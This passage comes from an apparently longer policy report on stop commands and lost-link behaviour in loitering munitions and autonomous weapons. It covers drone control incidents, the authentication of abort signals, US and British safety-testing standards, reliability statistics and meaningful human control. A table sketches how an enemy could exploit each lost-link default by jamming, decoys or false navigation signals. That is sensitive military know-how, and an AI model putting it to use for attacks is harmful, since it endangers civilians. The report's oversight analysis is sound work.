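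A link also has two directions, which can fail separately. The US Air Force lost two Predator drones within a month in 2009 after each lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. The one that crashed on 20 April was carrying a Hellfire missile (US Air Force, 2009). The other disappeared on 13 May, and the Air Force presumed that it had crashed, though nobody had found the site (*Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009). An operator without a return link cannot see what the aircraft is doing, although commands may still reach it. Jamming aimed at the weapon's receiver can block commands but leave the return link working, so the operator may watch the whole attack on video without being able to stop it.

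The weapon also needs a way to tell a broken link from an operator who has nothing to send. Commonly, the console transmits a short signal at regular intervals, and the weapon treats the link as lost after missing several in a row. Suppose the signal comes once a second and one in ten goes missing at random. A munition that reacts after three misses will raise a false alarm about once per 20-minute flight. If it waits for six, false alarms fall to about one in 900 flights, but at 60 metres a second it travels 360 metres before it reacts.

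### Five default behaviours

| Default | What it protects | What it costs | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the attack | People near a target that nobody can check again | Good attacks, sometimes because of a brief gap in the signal | Put a jammer beside anything worth defending |
| Return | The weapon, and people in the target area | Fuel and time, and a live warhead flies back to its own side | Follow it to the launch site, or mislead it with false navigation signals |
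| Wait for the link to come back | The operator's chance to decide | Battery life, and exposure to enemy fire | Keep jamming until the battery runs out |
| Self-destruct | Secret equipment, and people a stray weapon might attack later | The weapon, and possibly people underneath | Use one jammer to destroy a whole group |
| Continue | The attack | Any chance of calling it off | Set out decoys, knowing that no operator can correct the mistake |

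Designers can combine these defaults, for example by having a munition wait for two minutes and then return. The last step matters most, because a munition that can only wait will eventually fall with its warhead still on board.

A self-destruct mechanism can also go off by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays news reports that a Fire Scout helicopter's operator triggered its self-destruct function when a headset wire pressed the space bar. This is weak evidence, since the blog calls the headlines sensationalist.

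The choice between abandoning and continuing depends partly on how often operators stop attacks. Suppose an operator with working links would stop five of 100 attacks. If 40 munitions lose their links at random, abandoning those attacks prevents, on average, two bad ones and gives up 38 good ones. Many commanders would consider that too great a loss. The loss can also grow, because an enemy who learns that jamming stops the munitions has a strong reason to jam all of them, and then none of the 95 good attacks succeeds. If the munitions continue instead, jamming helps the defenders less and removes a protection for their own civilians.

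A weapon that continues when a stop command cannot reach it can either finish attacking a target an operator has already selected or search for new targets without an operator. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that do only the first. Outlook India reports that the operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack, after which the interceptor can guide itself. If jamming begins after that point, the operator can no longer recall the interceptor, but software still doesn't choose the target. Letting the weapon finish such an attack seems a reasonable compromise for most loitering munitions, provided that the selection expires quickly. If the link drops ten minutes before the dive, the radar truck the operator chose may have driven off and a bus may be parked in its place.

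### Two aircraft that did not come back by themselves

The default response to a lost link is also software, so it can fail too. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal, the helicopter should have returned to base but veered north-west instead. "That did not happen as planned," Commander Danny Hernandez said of the automatic return, as reprinted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

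The helicopter flew 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, reports that regaining control took about 30 minutes. The Register (2010) quotes a rear admiral who blamed a "software logic flaw", and adds that a user's action contributed. The Navy then restricted flights of that type of helicopter.

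A more serious case had occurred over Afghanistan the year before, when the US Air Force lost "positive control" of an MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* describes positive control as the ability to connect to the drone and send it control inputs. According to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area on 13 September 2009. It hit a mountainside, and no civilian injuries were reported.

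The official statement left out several details that emerged later. The pilot flew an F-15E and used a Sidewinder missile, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. The article quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that the order came only "after exhausting all options" to regain control. Leaked Pentagon documents reported by the New York Times in 2010 describe the Reaper as armed and heading for Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. At the time of the shootdown, the Air Force declined to speculate about the cause.

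Neither aircraft was an autonomous weapon or was attacking anything when it strayed, but both cases are useful because people regained control by a route that did not depend on the one that had failed. The Navy had a second station, and the Air Force had a fighter that did not depend on the Reaper's radio or software. But a fighter is a practical backup only for a drone that flies steadily long enough to be caught. A munition 25 seconds from its target would arrive before a pilot could intervene.

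### Securing the stop channel

A weapon must authenticate stop commands because an enemy could forge them. The US Department of Defense directive requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in keeping with the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. It does not cover the stop channel separately.

An authenticated command usually contains the instruction, a counter or time stamp, and a code that the console calculates from both using a secret key. The weapon holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. An enemy without the key cannot produce a matching code. The counter or time stamp lets the weapon reject a genuine stop command that someone has recorded and plays back during the next attack.

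Each of these checks can also reject a genuine command. If interference corrupts a single bit that the weapon cannot repair, the codes will not match. A replacement console may start from the wrong count, or the weapon's clock may drift so that a fresh command looks old. The Fire Scout got home because it accepted commands from a second station, which it could not have done if its designers had tied it to the station that launched it.

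Designers of an attacking munition can use simpler checks for a stop command than for an order to fire, because a forged stop wastes a munition while a forged order to fire can kill people. This does not hold for a ship's gun, whose crew depends on it. Designers could give each munition its own secret stop code and store only a scrambled version on board, so that an enemy who captured the munition could not work out the code. Any friendly transmitter with the code could then send it without having to match a counter or clock. An enemy who replayed the code would achieve nothing, because that munition would already have stopped and the others have different codes. Anyone who stole the whole list could stop every munition on it, so the army would have to guard the list as carefully as any other key.

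The stop code can be short. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an enemy who tried 1,000 a second for an hour would have roughly a one in five trillion chance of guessing it. A short code can also be sent slowly, which helps against jamming. If a video link carries 2 million bits a second and a stop channel carries only 100, a transmitter of the same power puts 20,000 times as much energy into each bit of the stop code, and sending the whole code takes 0.64 seconds. If the stop signal is spread over the same band of frequencies as the video, this could in principle overcome the jammer's 400-fold advantage in the earlier example, although a closer or more powerful jammer could still block it.

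A stop command might therefore get through when the video cannot. The operator would need a reason other than the video to send it, such as a call from soldiers who can see that the "radar" is a fire engine.

### Limits fixed before launch

When no command can reach a weapon, people can control it only through decisions they made before launch. A commander can limit which types of object it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Some treaty proposals would make such limits compulsory.

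Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must end the engagement or seek operator input. If the link is down, it can only end the engagement. But the directive has no separate clause on lost links, so a munition whose link is jammed may keep attacking while it remains within its permitted area and time.

Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon is more demanding, because operators must be able to end an engagement even when the system fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these passages imply that a weapon is not operator-supervised if it keeps attacking when jammed and people have no other way to stop it. It would then not qualify for the exemption from senior review that the directive gives some supervised defensive weapons. The directive does not state this explicitly, and a programme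 office could argue that a weapon only has to be "designed to" allow intervention.

Some limits are easier to enforce than others:

- **Duration** needs only a working clock on board, which radio jamming does not affect.
- **Area** requires the weapon to know where it is, and forces that jam radio links often jam satellite navigation too. If a munition's position may be wrong by 500 metres, a permitted square 3 kilometres across has to shrink to 2 kilometres, which cuts the usable area from nine square kilometres to four.
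- **Number of attacks** is simple for a single drone. Ten drones that cannot communicate may all attack the same truck.
- **Target type** depends on the recognition software, so it gives no independent protection when that software is wrong.

A short time limit can prevent many of the mistaken attacks that a stop command is meant to prevent. If two civilian vehicles enter the area each hour and the software mistakes one in 50 for a target, a munition that searches for four hours will make such a mistake about once in six flights. One that searches for ten minutes will do so about once in 150.

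Limits set before launch cannot account for anything people learn afterward, such as a ceasefire or a column of refugees on the road. A stop command lets people act on that information, and it becomes more valuable the longer the weapon is in flight. A shell is in the air for perhaps half a minute, so its crew will seldom learn anything new before it lands. A munition that searches for four hours without a link may be following instructions that its commander would have withdrawn three hours earlier.

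### Ten drones launched without a link

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes that the test took place two years earlier, which Homeland Security Newswire's account does not mention.

The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone company Aero Center. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom gives a detailed version in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack whatever their software recognised in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene.

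Nobody had planned to have a link during the attack, so this was not a lost link in the usual sense. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Human control was limited to choosing the area before launch and the number of drones to send. The drones were apparently not restricted to a narrow target type, since he also said that everything found in the area would be dead. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* relays Ars Technica's warning that such an attack needs careful planning and risks killing friendly troops or civilians.

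The evidence for the deaths is thin. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the people involved concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that no recording of the attacks exists and that Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test himself. Something else could have killed the soldiers, since they were on an active front. Kokhanovskyy's company supplied the technology, so he has a commercial interest in the story. But he described it as a single test that was never used more widely, and Glavcom attributes this to a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The government was discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

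### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike on 24 August 2026. Other outlets that summarized it agree on most of the physical evidence but draw different conclusions about how much the drone did by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence in detail, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, is the most careful about what that evidence proves.

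| What investigators reported | What Ukrainian officials and experts inferred | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. | Nobody was steering. | A drone on a pre-programmed route would not need an antenna either. |
| About six drones flew together, and none was transmitting. | No operator was watching the attack. | Radio silence alone does not show that a drone cannot receive commands. |
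| Two largely intact drones contained Nvidia computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. | The same type of computer chose the target in the fatal strike. | The published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. |
| An unencrypted computer held terrain images and code listing types of object. | The software had learned to recognise and attack propane tanks. | The code does not show what the drone was aiming at in its last seconds. |

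The third row matters because Homeland Security Newswire states without qualification that the fatal drone was found with an Nvidia chip. Ukrainian investigators say they examined that drone's remains, but readers of the New York Times article can see only the other drones. The evidence for autonomous targeting is mainly the code, which is known only through the Ukrainian experts who read it. In Rzeczpospolita's account, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) omits that condition.

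Meduza and The Insider both report that an operator set the drone's destination, although Meduza also calls the drone "guided entirely" by AI. The Insider writes that operators directed it to a specific gas station and that it chose its own target only in the final stretch. The drone had no antenna, so the operators must have set the destination before launch.

It is unclear from the published evidence whether this made the drone an autonomous weapon under the US definition. If the operators selected that gas station as the target and the software only chose which part of it to hit, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. If they selected only a type of target, sending the drone to the neighbourhood to attack any propane tank it recognised, it was autonomous.

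The three people died when the drone failed to get round a building next to the gas station, hit the wall and exploded. Nobody has shown that they died because the software chose the wrong object. The drone had no link, so nobody could have stopped it. But even a working stop command protects people only if the operator wants to end the attack, and these operators, who had meant to attack a civilian gas station, might not have wanted to.

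People in Zaporizhzhia have since started putting plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software, according to Rzeczpospolita. If a drone has no link, no operator can see through the disguise or intervene if the software mistakes something else for a propane tank.

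## How do militaries rate and test a stop function before fielding?

An army can test before a war whether its munitions turn away on command and what they do when the link fails. Two documents govern most of this work in the United States. Engineers rate a weapon's hazards under the Department of Defense's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012). Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow that standard and adds rules for testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions.

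The standard has changed little since 2012. The department issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, quotes the plan's instruction to include features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort", which is a stop command, in the safety reviews of future weapons. But the changes Hales lists only add civilian harm to the standard's aims, definitions and examples of requirements that a programme should identify. None of them mentions an abort or alters the risk tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force might prepare an 882F and then an 882G. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still lists Change 1 as the current version.

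### Severity, probability and a signature

Under the standard, a mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, leave someone permanently and totally disabled, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could leave someone partly disabled, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, or cost at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible. One death is enough for the top category, so the loss of an airliner with 290 people aboard gets the same severity rating as the death of one driver.

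The standard combines the two ratings in a matrix. The numerical ranges below come from an optional appendix, and programmes may get approval for different ones.

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
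| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training and warnings can never earn it.

A mishap probability means little unless engineers state whether it is per flight, per firing or per year of service. A mishap on one flight in 5,000 is remote for any single flight, but an army that flies 5,000 munitions a year should expect about one mishap a year.

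Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it, including test crews. Under the department's 2015 acquisition rules, the programme manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks required acceptance by the program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks by the component acquisition executive, the chief weapons buyer of a service such as the Army. A representative of the people who will use the weapon must also agree to accept serious and high risks.

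### Rating a munition whose abort fails

In an example with invented figures, a loitering munition's software selects a civilian vehicle on one flight in 500, and each of these attacks kills somebody unless the operator stops it. The severity is rated catastrophic. Without an abort function, the probability of a fatal mishap is 0.002 per flight, which is rated occasional, so the risk is high.

Now give the munition an abort that works 99 times in 100, and an operator who notices the error and sends the command in time on nine occasions out of ten. The probability falls to

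0.002 × (1 - 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00022

The probability that the abort fails is rated remote, so the risk is rated serious. If tests then show that the abort does not work, the rating goes back to high, and the decision to accept the risk moves from the program executive officer to the service's chief weapons buyer.

Raising the abort's reliability from 99% to 99.9% does not help much by itself. The probability of a mistaken attack going through falls only to about 0.00020, because the operator still misses one error in ten. The risk would drop to medium only if the operator and the abort together let through fewer than one in 2,000 mistaken attacks.

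The department would also rather not depend on an abort. The standard ranks remedies by effectiveness. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce it by changing the design. The next choices are engineered features that interrupt a mishap, then warning devices, then procedures and training. An abort is an engineered feature, but it works only if a display warns the operator and the operator has been trained to respond. Designing a munition so that it cannot attack wheeled vehicles would rank above relying on an operator to abort the attack, but the munition would then be unable to attack radars mounted on trucks.

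### What losing the override does to the software's category

The probabilities in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. According to the Department of Defense, engineers cannot use historical data to estimate how often a software function will fail, as they can for hardware. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with a control category, which depends on how much control the software has over dangerous hardware and whether anyone or anything can intervene.

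| Control category | What the software does | Work required if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
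| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant protection against each known hazard | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

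These labels do not match the directive's. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous under the directive, but its software may belong in category 2 of the standard if there is still time to stop the weapon.

In the earlier example of the munition diving at a fire engine, the operator could stop it in time at 60 metres a second but not at 100. Its software arguably belongs in category 2 at the lower speed, but the same code falls into category 1 at the higher speed because nobody can intervene. A broken abort also puts the software in category 1, as does an abort that runs on the same processor as the recognition software, because such an abort is not an independent mechanism.

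For a lethal weapon, categories 1 and 2 both require the fullest analysis, so moving from category 2 to category 1 adds no work. Losing the override does add work in two other situations. If the worst outcome is critical instead of catastrophic, engineers have to analyse the code in category 1 but not in category 2. A weapon that fires only with an operator's approval may belong in category 3, so a fault that lets it fire without approval would move it to category 1 and add the code analysis.

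A programme can skip this work, but its manager must then record the software's contribution to a category 1 risk of death as high, and either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

The display software on the operator's console falls into category 2 if the operator must react at once to what it shows. The software that shows the video in which somebody might recognise a fire engine therefore requires as much analysis as the guidance software. The note to this definition includes the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs to respond. Read literally, this means the operator never has time to spare, but the drafters presumably meant the opposite.

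### How engineers grade a defect

An optional table in the standard's appendix comes closest to grading a broken stop function. It grades a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. Applied to the munition, it gives the following results:

| Defect | Protection that remains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels a fire engine as a radar, and the abort works | The operator's stop command | Serious |
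| The abort does not work, and the munition has no other protection | None | High |
| The abort does not work, but a separate stop channel does | One | Serious |
| The abort does not work, but a separate stop channel and an independent arming lock do | Two | Medium |

The grade depends on what protection remains after a failure, regardless of which function failed. It therefore does not support a rule that a failed stop outranks every other defect, though such a rule may be justified on other grounds.

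The table's treatment of operators is generous because it counts one human action as equal to one working interlock, whether the operator has a minute to act or six seconds. Under this rule, the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have counted as a remaining protection.

When testers or units find a fault, they also file a deficiency report, which US forces put in one of two categories. Category I covers defects that could kill or severely injure someone, cause major damage to a weapon, or critically restrict combat readiness. Lesser defects go into Category II. A munition that does not stop is clearly in Category I, but so is a ship's gun that stops without an order, because the crew then loses its last defence against missiles. The standard describes a task in which safety specialists review deficiency reports, but contractors must perform it only if their contract lists it.

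### From the bench to the test range

The standard's appendix suggests several kinds of software test, including failure-mode tests and tests with out-of-range inputs, but it does not prescribe an order. It makes sense to start with tests in which mistakes would do little harm.

Engineers can connect the real console, radio and flight computer by cable on a bench and feed the computer a simulated dive. They send a stop command in every mode, measure how long the computer takes to steer away, and compare what the console shows with what the computer did. This test can reveal before fielding whether the software rejects "break off" during the last part of the dive.

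In fault injection, engineers deliberately freeze a processor, corrupt a message, set the clock wrong or hold a fin in place, and then try to stop the munition. Crashing the recognition software is one of the most informative tests. If the abort stops working at the same moment, the two share a common cause of failure that a diagram of the system may not have revealed.

Conflicts between commands depend on timing, so testers have to vary it. Suppose the munition has five modes and ten other commands that might compete with a stop. If testers try each command in each mode, at every tenth of a second from one second before the stop to one second after it, there are 5 × 10 × 21 = 1,050 combinations. At 30 seconds each, an automated bench could run them all in less than nine hours, whereas no army could afford to run them all with live munitions.

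Jamming tests can start in a shielded chamber, which keeps the interference away from other radio users. Engineers raise the jammer's power until the stop command no longer gets through, and repeat the test for the return link. The result should be a figure, such as the distance from a jammer of known power at which the stop command fails. Engineers also need to check that a munition does what its designers chose when it loses its link.

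Live trials come last. The munition carries an inert warhead and a separate cut-off, which should not share a radio, power supply or computer with the stop function. If the stop fails, a range safety officer can still end the flight, but the testers must record a failure even though nobody was in danger. The captain thrown into the water during the Navy's towing accident in 2025 had no way to cut off the drone beside him.

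Later software changes can invalidate a successful test. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the US Department of Defense requires testing of any further change to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. The department's test director can order extra tests of each new or revised operating state (roughly what this report calls a mode). If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may have to repeat its operational tests. A munition with eight states has 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions. Adding a ninth state raises the total to 72, and a stop command could fail during any of the 16 new transitions.

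The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed rapidly with new data. Speed matters because an army that discovers its munitions attack fire engines will want a correction within days. But each correction produces a new version of the software, and thorough retesting takes time. An automated bench could shorten the retesting by repeating the 1,050 combinations overnight.

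### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a stop function works in every one of n trials. If its true reliability were only R, the chance of such a clean run would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the reliability is at least R, testers need enough trials to make that chance no greater than 1 - C. This gives

n = ln(1 - C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
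|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A programme that reports 30 successful stops and no failures has demonstrated a reliability of only about 90%. A stop function that fails once in 20 attempts would still pass all 30 trials about 21% of the time. If one trial fails, testers can continue, but they then need 473 trials instead of 299 to demonstrate 99% reliability.

US test ranges aim for the last row of the table. Their common standard for flight termination systems, which destroy or disable a missile that strays off course, sets a goal of 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence. Nobody launches 2,995 missiles to prove it. The ranges rely instead on strict design rules, component tests and duplicate channels. Two independent channels that each work 97% of the time give a combined reliability of

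1 - 0.03 × 0.03 = 99.91%

Demonstrating 97% reliability takes only 99 trials of each channel without a failure, though the confidence that both channels meet that figure is then somewhat below 95%. The calculation also fails if the channels are not independent. If they all share a battery that fails on one flight in 200, the combined reliability cannot exceed 99.5%, however many channels the designers add.

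Production missiles usually do not carry the termination system, partly because an enemy might find a way to trigger it. A missile can therefore have a published reliability goal for stopping it during range tests but none for stopping it once it is fielded. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but the directive contains no numerical thresholds.

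The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the weapon will meet in use, which is easy to violate. If engineers run the same software on the same simulated dive 2,995 times, the result is closer to one trial than to 2,995. Trials without jamming also don't show whether the stop works under jamming. A single average over all conditions could hide one in which the stop rarely works, but demonstrating 99% reliability separately in four conditions takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 trials without a failure.

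It also assumes the weapon stays the same throughout. A new version of the software restarts the count unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the stop function. This is a practical reason to keep the stop function separate from the AI, as the department's 2021 guide for uncrewed vehicles recommends. The recognition software could then change every month without invalidating most of the evidence about the stop function.

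### Who approves an autonomous weapon

For most autonomous weapons, the directive adds two senior reviews to the usual approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

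Before development, reviewers check the test plans and the design, including whether the weapon will stay within its commander's limits. Before fielding, they check the test results. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

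None of these criteria specifies how often a stop command has to work, or how fast. The evidence only has to suit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. This lets reviewers be stricter with a munition that seeks out vehicles than with a gun that shoots at missiles, but they could also approve two similar munitions on very different evidence.

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new reviews if it goes beyond what the officials approved. Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's test rules.

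In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, so the tests are still formally required. In practice, developers have less reason to finish them if they don't face a review.

Other safeguards depend on a programme's size. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), which sets engineering rules for weapon programmes, requires independent technical risk assessments of major programmes before key decisions. The official who approves an assessment must be outside the programme's chain of command. Smaller programmes do not need an assessment, so a cheap loitering munition may reach its users without one, and a manager under pressure to deliver it on time may accept its medium risks.

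In December 2024 the department also issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a nearly finished weapon in realistic conditions. These tests can show whether troops are able to stop the weapon, but design changes, such as giving the abort function its own processor, are expensive to make this late.

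### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The directive gives much of the responsibility for operational testing to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The office oversees test standards, approves the test plans of major programmes and can order more tests after a software change. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, on the grounds that it was doing redundant work. The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut did not halve the amount of testing, but it left fewer people independent of the services to notice when the evidence for a stop function is only 30 trials without a failure.

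In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, the auditors surveyed ten officials from those projects. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, a nonbinding memo. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

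These figures do not measure how well anyone tests stop functions. The ten projects include tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as weapons. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The report has firmer evidence on staffing. The division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing but had not done so by 22 October.

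The pressure to move faster is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a 5 November memo updating instructions from late September. Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews must also go through that task force's legal adviser. Vincent reports no change to the safety tests, but officials who insist on more trials may now have to explain the delay.

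The risk of inaction is real and deserves to be on record. But a delay appears in a report within days, whereas a weak stop function may stay hidden until someone first needs to stop an attack, so an official who wants to avoid trouble will tend to approve. Recording the number of clean stop trials next to each "risk of inaction" would let the task force compare the two.

### The British safety case

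Britain relies more on a written argument. Under the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, a contractor must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. British practice also requires the people responsible to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Since November 2024, AI projects have also been subject to JSP 936, a ministry directive on dependable AI.

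If a munition has one stop channel and its makers have considered adding another, an American programme can rate the remaining risk as serious and ask the right official to accept it. In a British programme, somebody should also have to explain why the second channel is not worth its cost. The British requirement makes it harder to overlook an obvious improvement and encourages engineers to write down what they assume about the operator's reaction time.

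A safety case can also be completed without finding the real dangers. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had been done so badly that it missed dangers it should have revealed. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe. The American matrix can fail in a similar way, because engineers can choose a probability that produces the rating they want. In both countries, a reviewer checking whether a stop function works should look at the trial records before the rating or the safety argument.

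### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". This can be true of a particular weapon. As a rough example, suppose an interceptor would save two lives a month at a base under regular drone attack, and a full test programme takes six months. Fielding it at once would save 12 lives, so that is the better choice unless the flaws that testing would have found cause more than 12 deaths.

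Early fielding could well pass this test for an interceptor that attacks uncrewed drones over an army camp. A munition that searches for vehicles near a town is a much worse candidate, because each undetected flaw could kill several civilians. The argument for early fielding is also weaker at military bases in the United States. Vincent describes a surge of unauthorised drone flights over them, but the main fear there is surveillance, and airliners may pass overhead.

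Some delays come from how the Pentagon organises its tests and do not improve safety. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covers an earlier GAO report with 13 recommendations for updating test policy, meant to get weapons to troops faster. Better tools can also save time. If an automated test bench finds in the first month that a munition rejects a stop command, the programme avoids having to redesign the munition in its third year.

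An army can also gather evidence after it begins fielding a weapon. If 50 launchers each run one stop check a day with their warheads disarmed, they will produce 3,000 results in 60 days, slightly more than the 2,995 needed to demonstrate 99.9% reliability. These checks would test the radio and software in everyday conditions, but not during a dive while the radio is jammed. The army would need separate trials for that, and until it finished them it would have to keep the weapon away from places where a failed stop is likely to kill someone. It would also need people to collect and read the results. According to KJZZ, three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

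## What does meaningful human control require of a stop command?

Meaningful human control is the doctrine that people must keep real, informed and timely control over the use of force. No major version of the doctrine is satisfied by a stop command alone, and only some require one. Trials can show how often a stop command works, but whether a weapon needs one is a question of law and doctrine.

### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

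The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. In April 2013, the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks in a paper criticising the UK government's policy. That November, it gave diplomats in Geneva a memorandum, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, with three requirements. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested and the likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

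Under this version, a stop command is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. An artillery crew that knows its target, fires deliberately and is accountable for the result meets all three requirements, although nobody can stop the shell once it is fired. A ship's gun in automatic mode may fail the second requirement even if a sailor is ready to press the stop button, because the captain switched the mode on before anyone had seen the missile it fires at.

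In 2016 the group published a revised list that included the potential for timely intervention. On a plain reading, this requires a stop command or an equivalent. A shell is an awkward case because it can't be stopped once fired. The group could reply that a shell's flight is so short that the last timely intervention is the decision not to fire, but that reply does not work for a munition that searches for four hours.

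### Starting from the weapons people already accept

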